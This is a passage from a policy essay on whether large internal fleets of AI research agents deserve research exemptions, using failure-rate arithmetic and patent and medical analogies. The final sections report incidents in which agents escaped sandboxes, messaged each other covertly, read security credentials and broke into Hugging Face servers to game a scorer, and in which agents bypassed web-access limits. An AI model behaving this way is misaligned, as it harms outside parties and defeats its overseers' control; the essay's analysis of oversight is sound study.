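Instances are hard to count consistently. If an agent splits a task among ten subagents, the task occupies eleven instances instead of one. OpenAI includes subagents when it counts how many agents its researchers run at once, but another company might not. The count also doesn't measure speed, so a lab that had to stay below 20,000 instances could buy faster chips and get more work out of each one.

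Agent-hours are a better measure of work, since 20,000 instances running for 90 days and 5,000 running for 360 days come to the same total. But an hour spent renaming files still counts the same as an hour spent redesigning a training run.

Consequences may have little to do with any of these. Thousands of instances can spend a week on experiments that the lab then throws away, while one instance that puts a subtle fault into the successor's training data may affect everyone who later uses the successor. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because what a company does with its models in-house shapes what it later sells. REACH's one-tonne limit rests on the assumption that quantity is a tolerable substitute for consequences, which would need evidence in the case of AI research.

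External deployment usually exposes many people to an AI system, whereas automated AI research uses many instances to do a large amount of work. People who disagree about the research exemption mostly disagree about its consequences.

### Published figures on internal use

A leading company probably has more than enough computing power to run a fleet of 20,000 instances. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined. Epoch put the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, so OpenAI's share would be two to three million. Nobody outside the company knows how many chips one instance of a frontier model needs. If each instance needed one H100, the fleet would use 1% of OpenAI's share or less, and if each needed ten, it would use 7% to 10%.

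OpenAI's ratio for mid-August 2026 was 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. That is about 25 agent-hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for every researcher at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher ratio for the same month. Interactive agents at Anthropic ran six hours for every hour employees worked, or about two agents around the clock per person. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's covers the whole company and OpenAI's covers only its research organisation. OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly enough to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

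Both ratios measure running time, and a running agent may be idle. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic come from agents waiting for a person to respond. Because this is a share of the delays, it doesn't show how much of the six hours was spent working.

According to OpenAI, the median user in its research department produced 56 times as much output with the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. In engineering, the increase was 27-fold. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's heaviest users were running up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs. A legal limit on agent use that looked generous in late 2025 might have restricted the typical researcher by summer 2026.

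If a law counted only instances of the most capable model, a lab could stay under the limit without doing much less research, because it could use other models instead. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Other models' use rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total. Moving work to a weaker model might still reduce the danger, even if the amount of research barely changed.

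Computing power may be the easiest of these quantities for an outsider to check. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing measures of how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The company calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators, who would monitor such figures.

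For now, outsiders depend largely on what companies choose to release, as Anthropic's redactions to the METR assessment showed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists usage as one of four things companies should report, along with capabilities, safety mitigations and governance. Its framework covers both public documents and private reports to regulators, and the private reports might suit figures that would help a competitor.

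### Rare failures in a large fleet

The best argument that scale matters is about rare failures. The hypothetical lab's 20,000 instances work 480,000 agent-hours a day, equal to 60,000 eight-hour working days. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an instance does something harmful once in every 100,000 hours on average, such as deleting another team's data or sending confidential files outside the company.

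One instance that worked 2,000 hours a year, the hours of a full-time job, would do something harmful once in 50 years on average. An engineer who watched it for a 40-year career would have a 45% chance of never seeing a harmful act. The fleet of 20,000 instances, running continuously, would average 4.8 harmful acts a day, or 432 over the 90 days. Longer working hours explain only part of the difference, since a single instance that never stopped would still average one harmful act in a little over 11 years.

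This makes it hard to learn enough before the work starts. If the lab tested the model for 10,000 hours first, it would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful act. The fleet works that many hours in 30 minutes. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one harmful act per 100,000 hours, the lab would need about 300,000 hours without a single one, which the fleet completes in 15 hours. Scale can also help if the lab watches the fleet closely, because it will soon find out how often the fleet fails. Otherwise, it may not find out for weeks.

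The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that agents are working whenever they are running, and that every instance can access things it could damage. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

| Assumption | Harmful acts on the first day | Harmful acts in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 hours, constant, equal access | 4.8 | 432 |
| Agents spend half their running time waiting | 2.4 | 216 |
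| The lab's fixes halve the rate every week | 4.8 | 67 |
| Only 200 instances can reach anything they could damage | 0.048 | 4.3 |
| One per 100 million hours | 0.0048 | 0.43 |

The incident rate is unlikely to stay constant. A competent lab would investigate the first few incidents and change something, which could cut the total by more than four fifths. The rate could also rise if the lab gave the instances harder tasks or switched halfway through to a newer model that it understood less well.

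Equal access is even less likely. Most instances in a research fleet may be writing code in isolated environments where mistakes do little damage. If only 1% of them can affect anything important, the number of harmful acts over the 90 days falls from 432 to about four. But those instances would have permission to launch training runs or change shared code, so each act could do much more damage than the average one in the first row.

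The bottom row poses the biggest problem for the argument. If harmful acts are a thousand times rarer than in the example, the whole 90-day project has about a one in three chance of producing at least one. Most people would call that a good safety record, even though the fleet is the same size. The calculation multiplies a failure rate by a number of hours, so someone still has to find out the failure rate.

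### When the developer is the customer

Suppose the lab instead rented all 20,000 instances to another AI company for the same 90 days, and that company had them design and train its own next model. Most people would say that the lab had deployed its model externally, even though its only customer was doing research. The lab's own fleet runs the same model and does the same kind of work, so if the rented fleet counts as deployed, it seems arbitrary to say that the lab's own fleet does not.

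Product law sometimes accepts this reasoning. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, for example, covers machines that a company builds for its own use, but excludes those designed for research and intended for temporary use in laboratories. A legislator could therefore treat a company as its own customer and still exempt some of what it does.

The two fleets also differ in that the lab's own fleet has no outside users. An employer knows who its employees are, while a stranger with an account might use the instances for fraud. Employees also know far more about the model than a typical customer, and are less likely to trust it for something it can't do. This favours the exemption. But outsiders notice problems. Kwon and Casper point out that external deployment produces user reports, independent analysis, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, while internal deployment produces none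 of these. The company renting the fleet would at least see the results of its 43.2 million agent-hours and could complain about them.

Another difference is that a single company is responsible for everything. After an accident with the rented fleet, the customer could blame the model and the lab could blame the customer's instructions. With its own fleet, the lab has no one else to blame and can stop the work without asking anybody. OpenAI did this on 20 July 2026, temporarily shutting down a service it used for training when it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The lab also pays for any damage to its own systems, which gives it a reason to be careful with them. All this favours the exemption too, though less clearly, because the lab has much less reason to worry about damage to outsiders and no cautious customer asks for test results before signing a contract.

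The lab may also run its own fleet with fewer safeguards than a customer would get, which is a reason for more duties. Researchers need unrestricted models for some purposes, such as studying what a model does when nothing stops it. But the only apparent reason to use unrestricted models for thousands of instances that write training code is that they may get more done.

The internal fleet's wider access supports the same conclusion, but the gap may be smaller than it seems. Customers normally reach a model through a metered interface with limited permissions. A company renting a fleet could still let the instances into its own code and training systems, where they would be about as powerful as the lab's fleet is inside the lab. But it can't give them access to the lab's weights or to the training of the lab's successor model, so only the internal fleet can alter its own next version.

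The internal model is also likely to be newer. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Companies use such a period partly to test the model, so staff are using it when the company knows least about its faults. This is a reason for caution, but it would be odd to discourage companies from trying a model internally first.

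Whether these differences justify an exemption depends on the duty. If no one outside the company uses the model, there is little point in requiring instructions for users or a complaints procedure. But the lack of outside users is a poor reason to drop duties that protect everyone else, such as keeping the weights secure or reporting a serious accident. The rental comparison is therefore a better argument for particular duties than for treating the two fleets identically.

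### Sixty thousand engineers

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, has thousands of physicists. A very large engineering company might employ 60,000 engineers, who together would put in 60,000 working days each day, as many as the hypothetical fleet. Nobody says that these employers have deployed something merely because so many people do research and development for them. It is hard to see why scale alone should turn research by AI instances into deployment.

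The calculation about rare failures doesn't answer this objection. At one harmful act per 100,000 hours, 60,000 engineers would also commit 4.8 a day. Large employers do have accidents, leaks and the occasional fraud, and governments deal with these through workplace safety rules and criminal law, not by treating the research department as a product on the market.

Against an argument from scale alone, I think most readers would find this objection decisive, and they would be right.

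 The replies to it all bring in something besides the number.

One reply is that when AI systems do the research, an exemption for AI systems covers the workers as well as the product. A research exemption for a new engine leaves the engineers under ordinary law. An engineer who sabotages a project can lose a job or go to prison, and one who receives a dangerous instruction can refuse it or report it to the authorities. In automated AI research, the company remains liable under general law for much of what its systems do, but no one can punish or deter an individual instance.

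Another reply is that the AI instances would get less human supervision than engineers do. In a company of 60,000 engineers, other engineers see most of the work. If the hypothetical lab has 300 researchers, each is responsible for 200 eight-hour shifts of AI work a day. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, and agents at Anthropic worked only six hours for every human hour.

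A lab with enough spare chips could also double the number of AI instances it runs in an afternoon, while a company would need years to recruit another 60,000 engineers. But fast growth doesn't make this year's research a deployment.

### Copies with the same flaws

The reply most directly about scale is that copies of a model share the same flaws, unlike people. Sixty thousand engineers differ in training and temperament, so a trick that fools one may not fool another. Because the 20,000 instances have identical weights, a kind of error message that leads one of them to switch off a safety check may lead all of them to do so.

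Shared flaws can greatly change the pattern of harmful acts without changing their average number. If the instances fail independently, the lab sees about five harmful acts a day, and a day without any comes only about once in 120 days. If they fail only together, when some trigger sets off all 20,000 on the same day, the same average of 4.8 a day means that this happens about once in 11 years. Over the 90 days, the lab would then have a 98% chance of seeing no harmful acts and a 2% chance of seeing 20,000 at once. Real fleets will be somewhere in between. The more the instances have in common, the weaker the evidence of safety from three months without a harmful act.

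Shared flaws also weaken checking. Suppose one instance reviews code and misses one fault in ten, so 100 out of 1,000 faults get through. A second reviewer that makes different mistakes would catch 90 of those and leave ten. If the second reviewer is a copy with the same blind spots, all 100 remain, however many more copies the lab adds.

It is less clear how similarly the copies behave in practice. Two copies can handle the same problem differently because each has its own task and history of what it has read and tried, and because companies usually build some randomness into how a model picks its words. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (the running of trained models), according to Udinmwen. These averages show that the agents' weaknesses depend on the type of task, but not whether two copies fail at the same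 individual tasks, which is what matters for checking.

People also vary less than the reply implies. Engineers in one company often went to similar universities, use the same software and answer to the same managers. A whole department can go along with a bad decision because everyone is under the same deadline. Copies probably vary much less than people do, but the difference is one of degree.

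Identical copies also have advantages. The lab can test one instance and learn something about all of them, and when it finds a flaw, it can correct every copy at once. No employer can do that with 60,000 engineers. A lab can also have a different model do the checking, though two models from the same company probably share some flaws because they learned from similar data.

The reply partly succeeds. Because the instances share flaws, they are more like cars of the same model than a workforce. A design fault is in every car, which is why regulators test the design before the cars go on sale. But using many copies of something can still be research, as with the more than a thousand nearly identical magnets in CERN's largest accelerator. The shared flaws are a reason to test the model thoroughly before running thousands of instances, whether or not that counts as deployment.

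### What a large number can establish

Of two other hypothetical labs, the first runs 20,000 instances on mathematical puzzles, on machines with no outside connection, and deletes the results at the end. The second runs 20 instances that choose and edit the training data for a model that millions of people will use. A regulator with time to visit only one should visit the second, even though the first has a thousand times as many instances and does a thousand times as much work.

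Scale does rule out some defences. If an exemption exists because research is small in scale, a lab that has run 43.2 million agent-hours can't claim it on that ground. The lab also can't use a few thousand hours of testing without failures to show that there will be few failures in total.

Someone arguing that a lab loses the research exemption by running thousands of AI instances would need to show how often the instances do something harmful, what they can reach when they do, and whether anyone would notice in time. They would also need to show what the lab does with the output, because even a very large run can be an experiment if the lab is running the instances to learn about them.

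## The difference between studying a system and using it

Whether a lab is experimenting on its AI instances or putting them to work depends on what it does with their output. Suppose two labs each run 1,000 instances of a new model for a week on the same programming problems. The first lab already has good solutions and compares the instances' code with them. It records how often the model was right, then deletes the code. The second lab has no solutions, so it installs the code in the software it uses to train models. Someone who watched only the instances could not tell the two labs apart.

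In the first lab, the experimenters are studying the model. They don't need its code to work, and a wrong answer can be as useful to them as a right one. In the second lab, people rely on the code to do their own work. Relying on an output means acting on it without first independently checking that it is right. This is a matter of degree, since an engineer who tests every line relies on the model less than one who reads only the summary.

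When a model does AI research, study and use happen at the same time. Researchers use the model as an instrument to investigate something else and rely on what it produces, as an astronomer uses a telescope to study a star. The hypothetical lab with 20,000 instances can be doing real research on the successor model while it uses the existing one. So a company that proves its work is research has not yet shown that its model is not in use.

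Companies describe their own models in these terms. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. The company says AlphaEvolve made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind was no doubt studying AlphaEvolve as well, but a company that runs its data centres on an agent's suggestions is using that agent.

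### Experiments on an invention and experiments with it

Patent law has long dealt with this distinction. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention for some years. Many countries make an exception for experiments, so that others can test the invention and try to improve it. Courts and legislators have to decide whether the exception also covers someone who uses the invention to study something else.

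The *Agreement on a Unified Patent Court*, the treaty behind a patent court that many EU countries share, contains one such exception. Article 27(b) exempts "acts done for experimental purposes relating to the subject matter of the patented invention". *A guide to the UPC and the UP*, a handbook by the law firm Bird & Bird, divides this into two requirements. The act must be an experiment, and it must relate to the subject matter of the invention. The UK Court of Appeal, applying the British version of the rule, suggested that a trial run to show someone else that a product works may not count as an experiment.

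The second requirement is the one that matters for research tools. A biologist who looks at cells through a patented microscope is experimenting on the cells, not the microscope, so on a natural reading the exception doesn't protect her. But "relating to" is loose, and Article 27(b) doesn't mention research tools, so there is some room to argue that it does.

The American judge Pauline Newman stated the distinction more directly in 2003, in her partial dissent in *Integra LifeSciences I, Ltd. v. Merck KGaA*. The Scripps research institute and the drug company Merck had been making and testing variations on some patented peptides, hoping to find a drug that would stop tumours from growing new blood vessels. The majority of the court refused to exempt this work, and warned that a general research exemption would eliminate patents on research tools. Newman thought the majority had confused "investigation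 into patented things" with "investigation using patented things", and that the law had only ever permitted the first. Her examples of tools were a laboratory balance, an assay kit and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA. Her examples of study included an old case in which the Colorado School of Mines had cut up some patented machines to examine them.

The Swiss parliament has put much the same idea as the dissent into a statute. The Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property's *Patent law reform* explains the rules, which took effect in July 2008. Anyone may do research on an invention without the patent holder's permission, even for commercial reasons, as long as the aim is to learn about the invention. Using a biotechnological invention as a research tool requires a licence, but Article 40b of the *Federal Act of 25 June 1954 on Patents for Inventions* gives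 anyone who wants to use such an invention "as an instrument or means for research" a right to a non-exclusive licence.

A Swiss explanation of the rule, published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, also uses PCR as an example. PCR may be a finished commercial product for the patent holder, but it is an important research tool for other people. The same thing can therefore be an object of study or an instrument, depending on what a person is doing with it.

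A researcher can study a system and use it on the same day. A chemist developing a better enzyme for PCR might use ordinary PCR to copy the enzyme's gene. She is improving PCR, which Newman would have exempted, but she is also using it as a tool. Each use can be classified separately, so the runs in which she measures the new enzyme are study and the runs in which she copies the gene are use. The same applies to a lab whose model helps build its own successor. The lab is studying how to improve its models, but it is using the instances that write the code for that study as tools.

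Patent law shows that courts and legislators can distinguish studying a system from using it in practice, without asking whether the researcher hopes to make money. But it doesn't explain why AI systems used as instruments should be treated more strictly. Patent law protects inventors' income, and someone who invents a research tool would have hardly any customers if researchers didn't have to pay. That reason doesn't apply to an AI company running its own model, which needs no licence from anyone.

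### Research and practice in medicine

Medicine draws a similar line, based on purpose. After Senate hearings on human experimentation, the US Congress created a national commission in 1974 and told it to consider the boundary between research on people and accepted medical practice. The commission answered in *The Belmont Report* (1979), which still shapes American rules for research on human subjects.

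The commission defines practice as interventions designed solely to enhance the well-being of a particular patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge, usually with a written protocol. A surgeon who tries a new technique is not doing research merely because the technique is new. Practice and research can also occur together, as when a patient in a trial takes a new drug that may help while doctors collect data on whether it does.

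These definitions apply fairly well to AI research. When a lab gives an instance a bug to fix, it wants the bug gone and expects the instance to succeed, which resembles practice. The bug fix doesn't become an experiment just because the model is new. The lab needed the bug fixed before it could compare two versions of the successor model, and that comparison resembles research because it has a hypothesis.

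In American medicine, research carries extra duties that ordinary practice does not, so the commission recommended review for any activity with an element of research. AI law, by contrast, treats research more lightly than use. An equivalent rule would therefore apply the duties of use to any activity with an element of use. That would be very strict for AI companies, since a single engineer who kept one useful script from an experiment would trigger it.

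Jay Katz, one of the founders of bioethics, warned senators in 1973 that doctors were increasingly labelling certain studies as therapy so that the guidelines for experiments would not apply (Beauchamp and Saghai 2012, *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*). A research exemption gives AI companies the opposite incentive, to label everything research. A rule based on purpose encourages such mislabelling, because the people whose work is in question are usually the ones who state its purpose.

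Robert Levine, a consultant to the commission, began by arguing that nobody could divide the activities of health professionals into research and practice without overlap. The commission later decided that the two were independent and did not lie on a continuum, although they could coexist. Beauchamp and Saghai call this a politically astute compromise. Some of those involved did not think research was more dangerous than practice. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, suspected that Congress had simply assumed it was, and he and others pointed out that an innovative therapy might be riskier than a well-designed study. They had little scope to act on that. Robert Cooke, a commissioner, recalled that Congress would never have approved a commission with power over medical practice.

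So the best-known boundary between research and practice describes people's aims reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous their work is. An AI law that borrowed this boundary would have the same weakness.

### Deployment as an experiment

An older and more radical doubt about the line between study and use is that using a new technology is always partly an experiment. Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, argue that some things cannot be learned in a laboratory because they depend on real conditions. Engineers and companies learn them by putting the technology into service, which they usually call "implementation", and everyone nearby takes part in the test.

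One of their examples is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which started when a candle used to look for leaks ignited cable insulation. The main American study of reactor safety, completed the year before, had not considered that a cable fire could start a major accident. When the regulator later ran simulations that assumed one could, it found unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors. While supplying power, the plant had also produced knowledge that the safety studies lacked.

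Another example is Aegis, the US Navy's computerised defence system for ships. It missed six of 16 targets in its first demonstration. Its designers had planned for a confrontation with Soviet weapons, and could learn how it performed in other conflicts only when crews used it in them. In July 1988, the USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Official investigators blamed human error. Krohn and Weyer think this excuses the designers too easily, because the designers had too little data on how crews would work with the system under realistic conditions. The crew was relying fully on Aegis while its designers were still learning what it did.

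van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, develops the idea into a set of rules. He calls a technology experimental if there is so little experience of operating it that nobody can straightforwardly judge its benefits and risks from experience. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental, but Google Glass was when it came out. After more than 50 years, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, though it still is as regards waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. Introducing an experimental technology amounts to a social experiment, whether or not anyone planned it as one.

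Even if that is right, neither work would support a company that claimed its chatbot, with hundreds of millions of users, was still an experiment and should therefore be exempt. Krohn and Weyer think that society excuses scientists' errors only when work in the laboratory has practically no effect outside it. They conclude that real-life experiments call for a new distribution of responsibility, but leave open what legal changes that would take. Van de Poel treats being experimental as a reason for more conditions, and adapts three codes of ethics for experiments on people into 16 conditions for technology. Among other things, there should be no other reasonable way of learning about the risks, somebody should be able to stop the experiment, the people in charge should scale it up deliberately, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it.

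The word "experiment" can be applied so broadly that it no longer distinguishes anything. Krohn and Weyer recognise this risk and require, at minimum, hypotheses about what will happen, a situation that can test them, some arrangement for observing the effects, and an organised research process. A company that released a model and never looked at what happened would not meet these requirements.

Their argument does weaken one common defence of the line between research and use, that research deals with the unknown and use with the known. A new model in its first week inside a company is experimental in van de Poel's sense, but engineers are already using it, so uncertainty about a system doesn't show that nobody relies on it.

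Krohn and Weyer find experiments within what everyone calls use. Automated AI research blurs the line in the opposite way, because what the company calls an experiment includes use. One instance writes the code that loads the training data, a second launches a run that depends on this code, and a third grades the results. A researcher reads the third instance's report and decides what to try next. No product or customer is involved, yet every step after the first relies on the steps before it.

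When AI systems do the research, it also becomes hard to say who the experimenter is. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* points out that traditional experiments assume an experimenter who stands outside the system under study and can control it. That assumption fails for new technologies that depend on laws and human operators, because the experimenters belong to the society they are changing. In automated AI research, AI instances do part of the experimenter's job on a system of their own kind, sometimes by changing the software they run on. The human researchers are still outside the system, but much of what they know about the experiment comes from the instances.

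### Five hard cases

The distinction is only useful if it settles the cases AI companies face. Those below range from easy to awkward.

| Case | What the lab studies | What the lab relies on | Is the answer clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety evaluation | The model's behaviour | The test results, but none of the model's own work | Yes, for the model under test |
| Staff trying out a prototype | The prototype's abilities and faults | Any real work that staff keep | Only once one knows the task |
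| A model writing training data for its successor | The successor | The data | Yes, the writer is in use |
| A model grading its own training | The model | The scores it gives | The roles are clear, but one model has both |
| A checkpoint used for coding while training continues | The training run, and often the checkpoint too | The code | Yes, it is study and use at once |

In a safety evaluation, people rely on a finding about the model when they decide whether to release it. If the model gives dangerous advice during the test, the evaluators record it rather than follow it. But evaluators often have another model grade thousands of answers. They are using that second model as an instrument, even though the whole exercise is a test. The UK Court of Appeal's remark about demonstrations also suggests that a lab may not be experimenting if it already knows what an evaluation will show and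 runs it only to satisfy a regulator, although it is still examining the model.

Whether staff are studying a prototype or using it depends on what they ask it to do. An engineer might give it a task she finished last month and compare its answer with hers. The next day, she might give it a task due on Friday and send off the result. She would probably describe both as trying out the prototype, and she would learn something both times, perhaps more from the second. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, read the AI Act's research exemption as ending when somebody uses a system in a real environment with real data. That would separate her two tasks only if last month's task didn't count as real data, which is far from obvious. Asking whether she used the result in her work separates them more clearly, but someone would need to know what each employee did with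 each output.

When a model writes training data for its successor, the lab is studying the successor, and the data shapes the successor's weights. People usually can't check much of it. Suppose the model writes ten million examples, and one in 10,000, or 1,000 in total, teaches the successor something wrong. If staff read 5,000 examples chosen at random, they rely on the model for the other 9,995,000, and there is a 61% chance that they see none of the bad ones.

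Training on data that an AI system wrote can also be a way to study that system. A lab might train one small model on the system's data and another on data from people, compare the two to learn about the system's data, and throw both models away. If the system's data produces the better model and the lab puts that data into its real training run, the lab has started to use the system, even though neither the system nor its data has changed.

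Studying a system is harder to separate from using it when a model grades its own training. In one version of this, a copy of the model scores the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The lab studies and shapes the attempts, and it relies on the scores. The two roles therefore have different outputs, but any flaw in the model affects both. Suppose the model is slightly biased toward long answers. As a grader it gives them higher scores, so the training makes its answers longer. If the lab then updates the grader to match the newly trained model, the bias may grow stronger, and the scores will keep rising without providing an independent check on the answers.

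The lab could avoid the circularity by having people score a sample of the attempts and comparing their scores with the model's. For that sample, the lab would be studying the grader. One could still argue that nobody relies on the scores in any meaningful sense until somebody uses the finished model. If the lab deletes the model instead, the scores have affected only an experiment. This argument seems fair for a small test run but weak for a run meant to produce the company's next model.

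A checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights from partway through training, can be studied and used at the same time. Anthropic deployed early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 "for provisional internal use and evaluation" (quoted in Pistillo). The training run is still development, and the company can learn from how the checkpoint behaves. But engineers who keep code the checkpoint writes are relying on it, even though a later version is still in training.

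With checkpoints, it is unclear when testing becomes use. Anthropic described "increasingly broad uptake" of the snapshots, and a gradual spread like this has no obvious point at which the change happened. Three people might test a checkpoint on old problems, and a month later 300 people might be using it and depending on it, without anyone having formally decided that they should. The simplest rule would be that use began the first time somebody kept the output for real work, but a company would rarely know the date.

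### Every tool in a laboratory is used

A chemist relies on her balance, centrifuge, thermometer and graphing software without independently checking their output each time. *Patenting Biomedical Research Tools* (2004) quotes a US National Institutes of Health working group that defined research tools as "the full range of resources that scientists use" in the laboratory. If relying on a tool's output takes it outside the research exemption, there may be no exempt laboratories left, which would make the distinction too broad.

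The conclusion is less strange than it sounds. When the chemist works on a new compound, the exemption covers the compound. Her centrifuge still has to meet the ordinary safety rules for centrifuges, and nobody thinks this stops her from doing chemistry. Newman similarly says that research tools are as subject to patents as any other device, whether they are used for research or for another purpose. Saying that an instrument is in use means only that the rules for use can apply to it, and for some instruments, such as a laboratory balance, those rules are not very demanding.

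This answer is incomplete, because legislators have sometimes exempted instruments on purpose. The American and EU exemptions for research chemicals both cover some substances that laboratories use as tools. Article 2(6) of the AI Act also exempts systems "put into service" for research, which sounds more like an instrument than an object of study. The distinction between object and instrument is real, but many laws grant research exemptions without drawing it.

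Researchers also use AI instruments that few people would want to regulate. An astronomer might train a small model to sort a million pictures of galaxies by shape and then publish a paper on the results. She relies on the model as heavily as any AI company relies on its coding agents. If a law took away her exemption just because of that reliance, she would have to comply with rules meant for much more dangerous systems or go back to sorting pictures by hand.

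So the objection refutes the view that being an instrument is enough to lose the exemption, but it doesn't show that all instruments are alike. The chemist can test her balance in a minute with a weight she knows is 100 grams. Other astronomers can look at the galaxy pictures again, and if the model sorted some of them wrongly, the harm is a mistaken paper. A model that writes training code makes many choices that can't be checked against a known standard, and some of its mistakes may pass into a successor that people outside the lab will use. If the hypothetical lab deleted its successor model at the end of the 90 days, the 20,000 instances would still have been instruments, but their mistakes in its training data would never affect anyone.

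## Whether the research stays contained and supervised

Deleting the successor model would stop the mistakes in its training data from spreading, but it wouldn't undo anything the 20,000 instances had done outside the lab during the 90 days. An AI instance with network access may have effects far from the lab, and research with such effects isn't contained.

### How a model can do harm before release

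METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before release comes too late to prevent several kinds of harm. Before then, someone may steal the weights, or employees may misuse the model for their own ends. The model may also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research, copying its own weights to outside machines or persuading people to help it.

If a company withdraws a model from use, it ends the other two risks, but a thief can still steal the model file for as long as the company keeps it. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys anything.

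The comparison supports security duties for AI development in general. It is less relevant to automation, because a lab staffed entirely by people could also lose control of its weights or employ someone who misuses them. Automating the research increases the danger from unintended goals more than the other dangers, because the AI systems doing it need access to the infrastructure used to build the next model.

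Stix and colleagues explain why this danger may be greater inside a company than outside it. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so a company that wants faster research has a reason to weaken them. It also risks less damage to its reputation when only its own staff see the failures. Staff may discover a model's faults through use, after they have built it into their work.

An internal system's wider permissions also matter, because it might run the training code it has written without waiting for a person to approve it. In the worst case that Stix and colleagues describe, a system with such permissions secretly pursues its own goal and gathers resources while doing the company's research. They also worry that a company could use fast internal progress to gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders noticed. Containing the experiments would not help with that,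 because the harm would come from how the company used successful research.

Much of this was speculation in 2025, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged. They had no public evidence of what permissions companies gave their internal systems. A year later there was plenty of evidence about safeguards, most of it from incidents.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet connection.

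The trouble had started during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work alone began to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. By 26 May, one of them had reached the internet through that service. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July, but the agents regained internet access on the day the rebuild was finished. They entered Hugging Face's systems a few days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It also reports that they read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack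 on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their finding that 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had gone on to take part in the attack.

METR and Redwood found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first thought that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but they already had a way to produce answers. The agents thought the scorer might check how they had obtained those answers, but OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents had no need to break into Hugging Face.

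OpenAI was slow to discover that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

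In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. It later tested how often its models attacked the infrastructure around them, and found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. So the difference between internal and external safeguards was large in this case.

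OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted its weights and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models. It now requires AI monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Despite these measures, OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training again, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

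### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic reported milder incidents on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The report describes Claude running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data and getting around limits on its own web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies, briefed the White House and judged that the cases it had found had minimal effects.

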